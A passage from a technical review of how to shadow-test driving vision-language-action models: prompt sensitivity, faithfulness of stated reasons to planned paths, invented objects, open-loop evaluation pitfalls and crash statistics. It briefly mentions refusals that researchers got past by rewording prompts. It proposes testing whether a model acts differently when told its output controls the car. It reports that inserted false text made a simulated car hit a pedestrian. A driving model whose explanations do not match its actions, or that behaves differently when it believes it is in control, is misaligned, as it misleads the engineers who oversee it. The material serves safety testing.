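where p is the probability of overtaking. T runs from 0 to 1 as the time to collision with the oncoming car rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and F does the same as the time behind the cyclist rises from 12 to 24 seconds. B is 1 if another car is waiting behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the prompt asks for only a few sentences.

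With the other terms at zero, widening the gap from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds raises the probability of overtaking from 12% to 74%, as one would hope. A hurried passenger lowers the probability, which the researchers hadn't expected. The length of the answer has the largest effect. At the widest gap, asking for a few sentences cuts the probability from 74% to 4%. A length limit that a team added only to save time could therefore change how the car drives.

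Shorter answers didn't always make the model more cautious. When the researchers asked it to compare the options with no other traffic around, limiting the length of its answers raised overtaking from 77% to 97%. The paper describes the length limit for the counts in the table above in two different ways, so those counts are safer to compare with one another than with the later runs.

A shadow-test team can measure this sensitivity with little effort by running a few hundred saved clips, including ordinary driving, 30 times each with the service prompt, then doing the same for each of a few reasonable rewordings. The clips would come from real roads, an improvement on *CARE Drive*'s simulated images.

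Passengers' instructions are another source of variation. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, recorded human-driven cars in which either Google Maps or a passenger gave directions. On 87 manoeuvres that both announced, the app named the road 93% of the time and the passenger 1%. The passenger never gave a distance but used words such as "here" or "now" 44% of the time. A model trained only on the app's directions would receive very different wording from a passenger.

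Martinez-Sanchez and Greer replayed the recordings to test four driving VLAs, rather than running a live shadow test. Further training on drives with app directions cut the models' path errors on the passenger drives by 23% to 59%, but the instructions still had an inconsistent effect. A model can predict the human's right turn without relying on the instruction "turn right", for instance when the car is already slowing and moving over.

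To separate the two, they froze the recording at several distances from the stop line of real intersections and asked the model for each legal manoeuvre, including ones the driver hadn't made. Alpamayo 2 Super, one of the VLAs they had trained further, matched the requested manoeuvre 31 percentage points more often with an instruction than without one at 15 metres, and 18 points more often at 5 metres. Another, Qwen-Drive, followed a fixed command code more reliably than a sentence. A team could run the same check on clips from a shadow test, and measuring agreement with the human driver can't replace it.

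### Stated reasons and the path

A logged reason such as "slowing for the pedestrian" can save an engineer hours, but only if the pedestrian influenced the model's decision to slow. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They had people evaluate a driving model's reasoning, and better reasoning didn't consistently go with better paths. This may be because of how developers build these models. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

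It is easier to test whether the text improves the driving, because some models can drive without writing any. Ling and colleagues ran SimLingo with and without its text on simulated routes. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to predict when the text would help, and SimLingo's success rate rose from 67% to 76% when it wrote text only at those moments. The result covers one model in simulation, but it is a good reason not to assume that writing explanations makes a model drive better.

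The simplest check of faithfulness is whether the model's stated action matches its planned path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took scenes from real drives in which a model's text committed it to going left or right, and checked which side the planned path ended on.

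| Model | Recordings | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) |

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The check may be somewhat unfair to them, because their texts often describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left may not end up on the left if it then returns to its lane or is on a right-hand bend. Even so, an engineer who reads "nudge left" in such a model's log shouldn't assume that the path goes left.

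The same kind of check works for speed. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's AV Labs, compared stated and actual speed changes in a simulator. For a model called ORION, the two matched well, from 74% to 100% depending on the scenario and distance. For Alpamayo-1.5, they matched on only 13% of the road between 10 and 20 metres from a stopped car. The Alpamayo models brake early and then crawl while still generating instructions to slow down, so testers should look at the clips before they treat a mismatch as a fault.

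A match doesn't prove that the text guided the car either, because both could be responding to the same image. To find out, researchers keep the images fixed, replace the model's text with different text, and see whether the path changes. Manalu and colleagues also gave each model a harmless paraphrase of its own text, since any rewording may shift the path a little. Their measure is

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

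where D is the average distance between two planned paths. When they changed the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text, for example from a nudge left to a nudge right, Δ was 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so the text had about a fifth of the effect of the images. For AutoVLA and ORION, it mattered more whether there was any normal text at all than what the text said. Deleting it or replacing it with dots had nearly five times the effect of changing its meaning.

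Nguyen and colleagues found that although ORION's text matched its driving best, it explained that driving worst. Text that had once accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned path by 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order had almost the same effect, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

The studies disagree about how much Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its path. Nguyen and colleagues call the influence strong. When they inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. When they inserted "road is clear" while a pedestrian stood near the kerb, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when the model wrote its own text. A stopped car filling the lane was obvious enough that the false text made no difference. *CausalDriveBench*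 (2026), by contrast, reports no measurable influence on the same model's path, even from texts that called for emergency braking or hard acceleration.

Part of the conflict probably comes from the simulator. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images may make it rely more on text, so the effects they measured are upper limits. The size of the effect can also be interpreted in different ways. On single frames, their inserted text about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.35 metres over two seconds, which is clearly more than random variation but would be hard to see on a map of the two paths. Manalu and colleagues used real recordings, so their middle position, that text has some influence on Alpamayo-1.5 but images have much more, seems the most relevant to a shadow test.

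In a shadow test, if the model outputs both text and a path, software can check at every moment whether the two match. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes such monitoring while the car is driving, and a mismatch could also trigger the saving of a clip. Engineers have to run the replacement test afterwards, and they need access to the model's text before the model computes the path, which the maker of a remote model may not offer. Without that access, they should treat the reasons in the log as leads to investigate.

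### Missed and invented objects

Because a language model describes the scene, testers can check the description against what was there. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) counts three kinds of error in street images: objects the model invents, objects it misses, and objects it reports in the wrong number. The score for each image is

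hallucination ratio = H / |G ∪ L|

where H is the number of errors, G is the set of objects really there and L is the set the model lists. Suppose a street contains a car, a pedestrian and a bicycle, and the model lists a car, a pedestrian and a bus. It has missed the bicycle and invented the bus, which makes two errors among four objects, or 0.5.

For driving, this score treats missed and invented objects too much alike. Missing the bicycle could kill someone, while inventing a bus would usually cause needless braking. The prompt in that study also told the models to leave out pedestrians on the sidewalk, so a child about to run into the road wouldn't count. A shadow-test team should report missed and invented objects separately and by type, and should include people near the road.

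Distance also matters. In their simulator, Nguyen and colleagues placed a single hazard on each route and had three language models label what each driving model wrote. The labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of 200. The table gives the results for a pedestrian in the car's lane.

| Distance to the pedestrian | ORION mentioned the pedestrian | Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the pedestrian | ORION invented something | Alpamayo-1.5 invented something |
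|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 39% | 76% | 72% | 19% |
| 10 to 20 m | 25% | 76% | 60% | 18% |
| Under 10 m | 100% | 86% | 50% | 17% |

ORION mentioned the pedestrian reliably only within 10 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h would need 16 metres to stop, even if it braked immediately. ORION also got the colour of red lights wrong nearly half the time at close range. An average over all distances would hide both problems.

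A model may detect an object but leave it out of its text. A stopped car in the next lane appeared in Alpamayo-1.5's text 99% of the time from far away but only 72% of the time at medium range, apparently because the car no longer mattered to the model's driving. To help distinguish an omission from a failure to detect, a team can ask the model directly about the object in the saved clip, although the question itself may prompt a "yes".

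The objects a model invents in its text also affect its driving. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 got stuck in all four simulated runs while its text described obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text telling it to accelerate, it completed the route every time. In a shadow test, the human would have driven on. The log would contain some false descriptions but no sign that the car would have blocked the road.

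The simulator also supplies the correct labels, which a real road doesn't. In a shadow test, people have to label the images, or software has to work out what was there from laser scans and later frames. Labelling every frame is too expensive, so a team would label a random sample. Rare objects, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing at night, may then appear too seldom to give a useful rate.

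Testers can also remove a real object from the images. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason changed from a truck blocking the left side to a vehicle entering from the right, and its stated action changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its path stayed about the same. This test works well on shadow clips because it uses real images and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

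### What testers can and can't measure

A model might also behave differently when told that its output moves a car. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the refusals that Ramabadran and colleagues overcame by rewording the prompt. A shadow-test team could run the same clips with two prompts, one telling the model that its output controls the car and the other that it goes only to a log. A large difference would be a warning that the shadow results might not carry over to a model in control. No difference would show only that the model didn't react to the sentence. A model in control would also see the car respond to its commands, while a model in a shadow test might work out from the images that the car doesn't.

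The table sorts these properties by whether a team can measure them in a shadow test, counting later reruns of the saved clips as part of the test.

| Property | In a shadow test | What it takes, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time from image to answer | Measurable | The computer, network and prompt that the model would use in service |
| Time from answer to braking | Not measurable | The shadow system never sends a command |
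| Consistency on the same scene | Measurable | Many reruns of clips with the exact input and settings |
| Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt | Measurable | Reruns with several reasonable wordings |
| Following a passenger's instructions | Partly measurable | Reruns can request other turns, but the car never makes them |
| Match between stated action and path | Measurable | A model that outputs both, and a human check of mismatches |
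| Whether the stated reason shaped the path | Partly measurable | Access to replace the text before the model computes the path |
| Missed and invented objects | Partly measurable | Independent labels, and enough examples of rare objects |
| Effect of telling the model that its output moves a car | Partly measurable | Reruns can test the wording but not real control |
| Recovery from the model's own mistakes | Not measurable | The human's driving determines what the model sees next |

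## Why can a model that never steers look better or worse than it is?

In a shadow test, the human driver keeps correcting the model's mistakes. Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and every path the model plans points 0.5 degrees too far to the right. After t seconds at speed v, a car following such a path would be off to the side by

y = v × t × sin(0.5°)

Suppose a model's planned path drifts sideways by about 17 centimetres a second. After half a second, it is 9 centimetres off. If the test restarts the model from the real car's position every half second, each restart erases the error, and the log shows the same small error all day. With the model in control and nothing to correct the error, the car would be 1.7 metres off after ten seconds, about half the width of a lane.

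Many models would steer back well before then, but the log looks the same either way because the human driver never lets the car drift far enough to test this.

Average errors hide the difference too. If one model always points 0.5 degrees to the right and another alternates between right and left every half second, both have logged errors of 9 centimetres. If they were steering, the first car would keep drifting right, but the second would never be more than 9 centimetres off course. A steady steering fault is worse than a fixed error in direction. One that turned the car by an extra 0.5 degrees every second would put it only 2 centimetres off course after half a second, but 8.7 metres off after ten seconds.

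### How small errors can grow

Most driving models learn at least partly by imitating recorded human driving. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the errors of such a model can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

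J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive, T is the number of decisions in it, and ε is the probability that the model chooses differently from the expert.

The formula assumes that every decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the model's choice either matches the expert's or doesn't, with no credit for coming close. In the formula, ε is an average over the situations the expert gets into, much like the disagreement rate in a shadow test. The formula does not assume that the model can recover from a mistake. In the worst case, one wrong choice brings the full penalty on every decision after it. The model has T chances to make that choice, and each can add a total penalty of up to T.

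Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with the human once in 10,000 decisions. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions (T = 600), so a shadow test would find 0.06 disagreements on average. Under the formula, the extra cost could be up to 36. In a ten-minute drive, the expected disagreements rise tenfold to 0.6, but the possible extra cost rises a hundredfold to 3,600.

Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which errors grow this way. Each output depends on the one before, so a mistake carries forward until another mistake cancels it. Over 600 steps, a model that always receives the correct previous output, like a model in a shadow test, makes 0.06 mistakes on average. With the same error rate, a model that has to use its own previous output, like a model that is driving, gets about 17 outputs wrong.

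Driving is usually more forgiving, because a driver can steer back from half a metre off-centre. If an expert who took over after any single mistake could put things right at an extra cost of no more than u, Ross and colleagues show that the bound falls to

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

With u = 10, the possible extra cost of the one-minute drive is 0.6 instead of 36. But ε now means the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, which a shadow test can't measure. Their remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, also requires the model to act. It records where the model ends up, asks the expert what to do there and retrains the model on the answers.

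Steering and speed vary continuously, so a model almost never matches the human exactly, and counting matches and mismatches is no longer useful. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effects of a small push die away. The result covers imitators that respond smoothly and predictably to their inputs and learn only from demonstrations. Imitation works much better if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations.

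In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, random control inputs at first produced larger errors than the trained controllers. But those errors didn't build up, and random control ended up doing better than every trained controller. Stopping the test early would have given the wrong ranking. The researchers designed the simulated system to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a road.

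### Does a low error predict good driving?

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested this in a driving simulator. They trained 45 small neural networks to steer from camera images and measured each network's steering error on recorded drives. They then let the networks steer on 25 trips through a town that wasn't in the training data, while an expert program controlled the speed.

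Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a strength of 0.39, so steering error accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a large steering error during a turn, but too briefly to change its average much.

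Absolute steering error had a correlation of 0.61 with success, compared with 0.39 for squared error, perhaps because squaring gives a few large errors so much weight. Adding images from two side cameras, which faced 30 degrees to the left and right, raised the correlation for squared error to 0.77. A side camera sees roughly what the front camera would see if the car were pointing the wrong way, so these images test whether the network would steer back.

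This study is old and the networks were tiny by current standards, so the exact figures won't apply to language models, but the side-camera idea still looks useful. A shadow-test team could give the model an image from an angled camera as though it came from the front camera, and check that the planned path turns back toward the road. The images would be real, and nobody would have to drive badly to collect them. An angle of 5 or 10 degrees would be more realistic than 30.

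### Copying the driver's current motion

Most driving models receive the car's speed as an input, and often its acceleration or recent path. In a shadow test, all of these result from the human driver's latest decisions, so a model can score well by predicting that the driver will keep doing the same thing.

A model that ignored the cameras and repeated whatever the car was doing a tenth of a second earlier would look good in shadow mode. Suppose a driver at 40 km/h brakes at 3 m/s² for a cyclist and stops after 3.7 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the driver is braking at 37 moments, and the model misses only the first, so its miss rate is under 3%. If the model were in control, it would have no braking to copy, and the car would hit the cyclist.

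In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) found this problem in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives from Boston and Singapore. They trained a small network that received no camera or laser data. It predicted the human driver's path over the next three seconds from the car's past path alone, with an average error of 0.97 metres. When they added acceleration, speed and a navigation command, the error fell to 0.29 metres, lower than the 0.37 metres of the best camera-based planner in their comparison.

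The navigation command also revealed part of the path the model was supposed to predict. Following common practice, Zhai and colleagues set it to "turn left" whenever the human's car would move more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds. Shadow testers can avoid this leak by using the command the car's navigation system gave at the time.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then examined how much existing planners relied on the cameras. The table gives some of their results. All of these planners knew the car's speed.

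| Planner | Camera images | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Normal | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | Normal | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD | Blank | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| Small network | None | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | None | 0.83 m | 8.6% |

Blanking every camera left VAD unable to detect anything but increased its average error by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed it received, with the cameras working normally, raised the error to 3.19 metres. It helps explain this that cars were driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. Distance error alone is also not enough to compare models, as UniAD had a larger average error than the small network but hit the edge of the road about half as often.

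Benchmarks have improved since. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced one that uses difficult scenes, such as unprotected turns and dense traffic, and also tests planners from positions away from the path the human drove. On its leaderboard in March 2026, a network that was given only the car's own motion scored 14.1, while the best planner without privileged information about the scene scored 54.5.

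Manalu and colleagues' tests of Alpamayo-1.5 suggest that newer models may also rely more on the cameras. A shadow-test team should still check its own model, which is easy to do by rerunning saved clips with blank images, or with the right images and the wrong speed. It should also report results separately for the first half second after the driver starts to brake, accelerate or turn, because the car's motion barely shows the change yet.

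### Traffic that can't react

Recorded traffic can't respond to the model's choices, so a test can show a crash that the other driver would have avoided by slowing down. The same can happen with VAAFO's virtual cars.

Shadow-mode testing can also hide danger, because other road users don't react to the model's planned path. If the model would have pulled out just in front of a motorcyclist, its path might clear the recorded motorcycle by a metre. Had the model been driving, the motorcyclist might have braked hard and fallen.

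In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested three driving programs at simulated intersections based on drone recordings from four Chinese cities. In the replay test, the program drove its own car while all other road users followed their recorded paths. In the reactive test, a neural network controlled up to five of the nearest relevant road users within 25 metres, so they could respond to the car.

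| Driving program | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| RiskIDM, which follows written rules | 3.0% | 29.6% |
| ASAPRL, a trained driving policy | 58.4% | 69.1% |
| QCNet, a trained motion predictor | 52.9% | 50.4% |

QCNet did slightly better in the reactive test than in replay on every measure Li and colleagues report, including leaving the road and breaking traffic rules. Their figures therefore don't quite support their description of the reactive test as much harder for all three programs. The three programs ranked in the same order in both tests, but RiskIDM's collision rate was ten times higher in the reactive one. So replay could be useful for choosing between programs and still give a very misleading estimate of how often one of them would crash.

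The reactive figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues warn that their simulated road users can behave unrealistically in difficult conflicts, which may have caused some of RiskIDM's extra collisions. None of the three programs is a language model. In both tests the program's decisions moved its own car, which never happens in a shadow test with restarts, so the comparison shows only the effect of other road users' reactions and leaves out the drift problem.

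### A cautious model behind a fast driver

A shadow test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the human driver may put it in a position it would never have reached by itself. Suppose a driver approaches a row of parked vans at 50 km/h. The model has been logging "slow to 30" for several seconds. A pedestrian then steps out 15 metres ahead, and the model takes half a second to output "brake".

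At 50 km/h, the car travels 6.9 metres in that half second, which leaves 8.1 metres. To stop in that distance it would have to brake at about 12 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage, so the testers record a collision. If the model had been driving, the car would have been doing 30 km/h when the pedestrian appeared. It would have had 10.8 metres left after the delay and could have stopped by braking at 3.2 m/s². The testers blame the model for a crash that following its advice would have prevented, and they probably also count each "slow to 30" as a disagreement.

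A model can also look better than it is when the human drives more carefully than it would. If the driver slows to 30 before the vans while the model logs "continue at 50", the car is already going slowly enough when the pedestrian appears that the model's decision to brake comes in time. Scoring only that moment will make a cautious model and a reckless one look more alike than they are.

Reviewers can correct for some of this by looking at the seconds before the critical moment. If the model had already logged a lower speed, they can work out roughly where the car would have been and judge the later decision from there. This works for a few seconds of simple slowing down, but not if the model would have taken another lane or street, because the recording can't show what was there.

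The choice of drivers also affects how good the model looks. Careful professionals seldom get into difficult situations, so the model's results will look good but leave out many of the situations that a less careful model would create if it were steering. Ordinary drivers provide more variety. A team should at least report who drove, and compare the model's results across several drivers before crediting the model with a safe drive.

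### Reweighting what drivers did

Statisticians have a method for estimating how well one decision-maker would have done from the records of another, called off-policy evaluation. It counts some of the recorded outcomes more heavily than others. Each outcome gets the weight

w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

where s is the situation, a is the action the human took, π(a|s) is the probability that the model would take that action in that situation, and μ(a|s) is the probability that a human would. If the model would take an action twice as often as people do, its outcomes count double.

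In an invented example, human drivers approach a yellow light 1,000 times, all at about the same speed and distance. They stop 80% of the time, and the model would stop 40% of the time. A "conflict" is a moment when someone has to brake hard or swerve.

| Driver's action | Approaches | Conflicts | Weight | Weighted conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 800 | 8 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 4 |
| Went through | 200 | 4 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 12 |

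The human drivers had 12 conflicts in 1,000 approaches (1.2%), and the weighted total for the model is 16 (1.6%). The estimate uses real outcomes, including how real people reacted, and needs no simulator. Testers can estimate π for a language model by running the same clip many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

The method fails if people never do what the model would do. No sensible driver continues at 40 km/h toward a cyclist who has just pulled out, so μ is zero for that action and there are no outcomes to reweight. People are likely to avoid the most dangerous decisions a model could make, which are the ones testers most need to know about. If one driver in 10,000 did continue, perhaps while looking at a phone, the weight could be as high as 10,000. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on whether that one driver hit the cyclist.

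Long sequences of decisions are hard to evaluate even when the model drives much like a person, because testers have to multiply the weights of all the decisions in a sequence. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and the human matches it 95% of the time, independently at each step. At ten decisions a second, a ten-second stretch contains 100 decisions, and the probability that the human matches the model on all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Every other stretch gets a weight of zero, so more than 99% of the data contributes nothing.

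The method also assumes that s includes everything relevant that the driver knew. A driver may go through the yellow light only when the mirror shows a truck close behind. If the log has no rear-camera footage, the method will overestimate or underestimate how safe it would be for a model that can't see the truck to go.

Off-policy evaluation works best for single choices where people sometimes take each option, such as whether to go at a yellow light or accept a gap in traffic. A fleet with many different drivers helps because together they take more of the possible actions. The testers should publish the largest weights and the number of events behind them, so readers can see whether a few unusual drives determine the result.

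### Continuing the drive in simulation

Testers can try to restore the missing consequences by letting the model drive on from the recorded moment in a simulator. Recent work partly supports this approach.

Pseudo-simulation, the method behind Cao and colleagues' benchmark, gives some information about whether a model can get back on course. The model first plans a four-second path from a real recording. Software moves a simulated car along the path and scores it much as NAVSIM does. The model then plans another four seconds from each of about a dozen artificial scenes, set around the place the human driver had reached after the first four seconds. Their starting points are up to 2 metres to either side of that place and at 5-metre intervals along the road. Before the test begins, Cao and colleagues rebuild the recorded scene in 3D and render images from these new positions.

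The artificial scenes that are closest to the end of the model's first path count most. Each has the weight

w = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from that endpoint and σ sets how fast the weight falls. The software averages the second-stage scores using these weights and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. A model that plans a good path from the human's position but can't recover from half a metre to the side will therefore lose points.

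Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation with a full eight-second simulation for 83 planners. The pseudo-simulation scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in the full simulation's scores, and the first stage alone accounted for about 70%. Average displacement error had almost no relationship with the full simulation's scores. Most of the improvement over displacement error therefore came from scoring the planned path for safety and progress, which a shadow-test team can do without making artificial images.

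These correlations are much stronger than the ones Codevilla and colleagues found, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Cao and colleagues included very simple planners, such as ones that hold a constant speed, and scores are easier to predict when some planners are obviously bad. Codevilla and colleagues left out the worse half of their models. Cao and colleagues also gave their 83 planners the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the correlation doesn't test whether the artificial images are good enough.

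In a separate check of the images, a camera-based planner scored 62.3 on the real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, so the rendering itself did little harm. The planner scored only 44.2 in the second-stage scenes, which are away from the human's path. Its ability to recognise roads and vehicles hardly changed between the two artificial sets, so Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfamiliar positions. A shadow test with restarts would miss this kind of weakness.

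The method also suits slow models. It needs about 13 answers per scene, compared with 80 for the full simulation, and the second-stage answers can be computed in parallel. A language model that takes four seconds per answer would need 52 seconds of computing per scene instead of more than five minutes. But rebuilding each scene takes one to two hours, so 300 saved clips would need 300 to 600 hours on one machine.

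To cover its eight seconds, pseudo-simulation adds assumptions about how other road users behave. Simulated cars follow the centre of their lanes and adjust their speed by a simple rule, and pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the model does. The method also ignores a rule violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a sensible detour around an obstacle, but it can also leave a bad habit that the model has copied unpenalised. Cao and colleagues checked the scores only against another simulator, so they don't claim that the scores predict results on real roads.

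World models, the neural networks that predict how a scene will develop, offer another way to continue a drive. Their makers often say they can show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual method produces a plausible future rather than the one that would have followed on that particular drive. The network receives only a new action and the recording up to the moment of decision. If a red car came out of a side street two seconds later, it would still have come out had the model accelerated, but the network cannot infer that from the earlier images.

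A real drive happens only once, so it can't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues used a simulator instead, running 186 short scenes three times each: once as recorded, once with a different action by the car, and once with that action but without the event, such as a red car coming out. They scored each prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means it matched the future without the event, 1 means it matched the correct future, and 0.5 means it was equally close to both.

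The two world models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, so on average their predictions looked more like the event had never happened. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers added what the recording showed after the moment of decision. Their software estimates the distance to each part of the recorded image, works out how it would look from the car's new position, and has the world model fill in the gaps. Shadow testers always have this later recording, so they can use the same method.

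The score is somewhat lenient. When Zhang and colleagues pasted in images from a different scene with a similar event, the predictions still scored about 0.6, although they looked very different from the correct images. A team should check the other car's position and speed, not just whether the prediction contains a car. The new actions were also simple, since the car only sped up, slowed down or stopped abruptly along the same path, without changing lanes.

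All of these predictions cover one second. Zhang and colleagues chose this period because they assume nobody else reacts to the car's new action, and people need about a second to respond. At 40 km/h, the car covers 11 metres in that time. One second is enough to correct the camera's viewpoint for a slightly different speed, but if a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the prediction ends before the car reaches them.

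Simulated continuation therefore corrects for drift better than for the missing reactions of other road users. Over a few seconds, the road, the parked cars and the laws of motion are well known, so testers can learn a good deal about whether the model would steer back or brake in time. Over longer periods, the result depends increasingly on how the simulation assumes other people will behave. In Li and colleagues' intersection tests, changing how other road users behaved raised one program's collision rate from 3% to almost 30%. An engineer looking for faults can watch such a crash and decide whether it is believable. To estimate a crash rate, testers would first have to show that the simulated people behave like real ones around this particular model. The shadow log can't supply that evidence because the model has never driven among real people.

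## How many shadow miles would say anything about crashes?

US drivers cause about one death in every 90 million miles, so even a model many times worse than they are would probably get through a million miles in shadow mode without making a decision that would have killed someone. If reviewers find no such decision in a million miles, that is little evidence that the model is as safe as a human driver.

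### The rule of three

If deaths occur independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−λn)

A clean record can't show that the rate is zero, but it does make high rates implausible. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about

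λ = 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a million miles without a death gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3 deaths per million miles, which is more than 270 times the US death rate.

The best-known application to automated driving is a 2016 report from RAND, a US research organisation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than people. They used the exact form of the rule:

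n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence level, 0.95, and R is the probability of getting through one mile without a death. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

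The latest full-year rate is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. The full year is the better basis because death rates vary with the season.

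These distances are minimums. The fleet needs 431 million miles to show the same thing if one death occurs, and 572 million if two occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which testers would observe 96 deaths. The national rate also covers motorways and motorcycles, so it may be the wrong benchmark for a model meant only for city streets. If the human death rate in the model's operational design domain is half the national rate, the required distance doubles.

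Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock list 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that it does no worse, a system would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash, distances a small test fleet could cover.

### Counting crashes that never happened

Shadow mode seems to make that distance easy to reach. If 400,000 customers' cars each drove 30 miles a day while running a model in shadow mode, they would cover 272 million miles in 23 days.

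But those miles can't go into the formula, because a shadow system can't crash. The count of its crashes would be zero for any model at all, including one that logged "continue" at every red light. The human driver's crashes can't stand in for them, since a different driver caused or failed to avoid them. Testers have to count predicted crashes instead, meaning moments when a reviewer or a simulation concludes that the model would have crashed. The rate they observe is then

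predicted rate = sλ + f

where λ is the rate at which the model would really have crashed, s is the share of those crashes that the prediction catches, and f is the number of false predicted crashes per mile. In the rule of three, s is 1 and f is zero.

Even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false crashes than real ones. Suppose a model would crash twice in every million miles if it were driving, which is close to the human rate for reported crashes. It would then crash 20 times over 10 million shadow miles. The triggers save one clip every 100 miles, or 100,000 clips, and a simulation continues each one. If the simulation recognises 90% of the real crashes and wrongly predicts a crash in 1% of the harmless clips, it will report 18 real crashes and about 1,000 false ones.

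| | Clips | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Model would have crashed | 20 | 18 |
| Model would not have crashed | 99,980 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,018 |

The testers would report about 102 crashes per million miles, some 50 times the true rate. They also couldn't tell this model from one twice as dangerous. The more dangerous model would have 1,036 predicted crashes, only 18 more, while chance typically moves a count of this size by about 32. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.02% just to make false crashes as rare as real ones.

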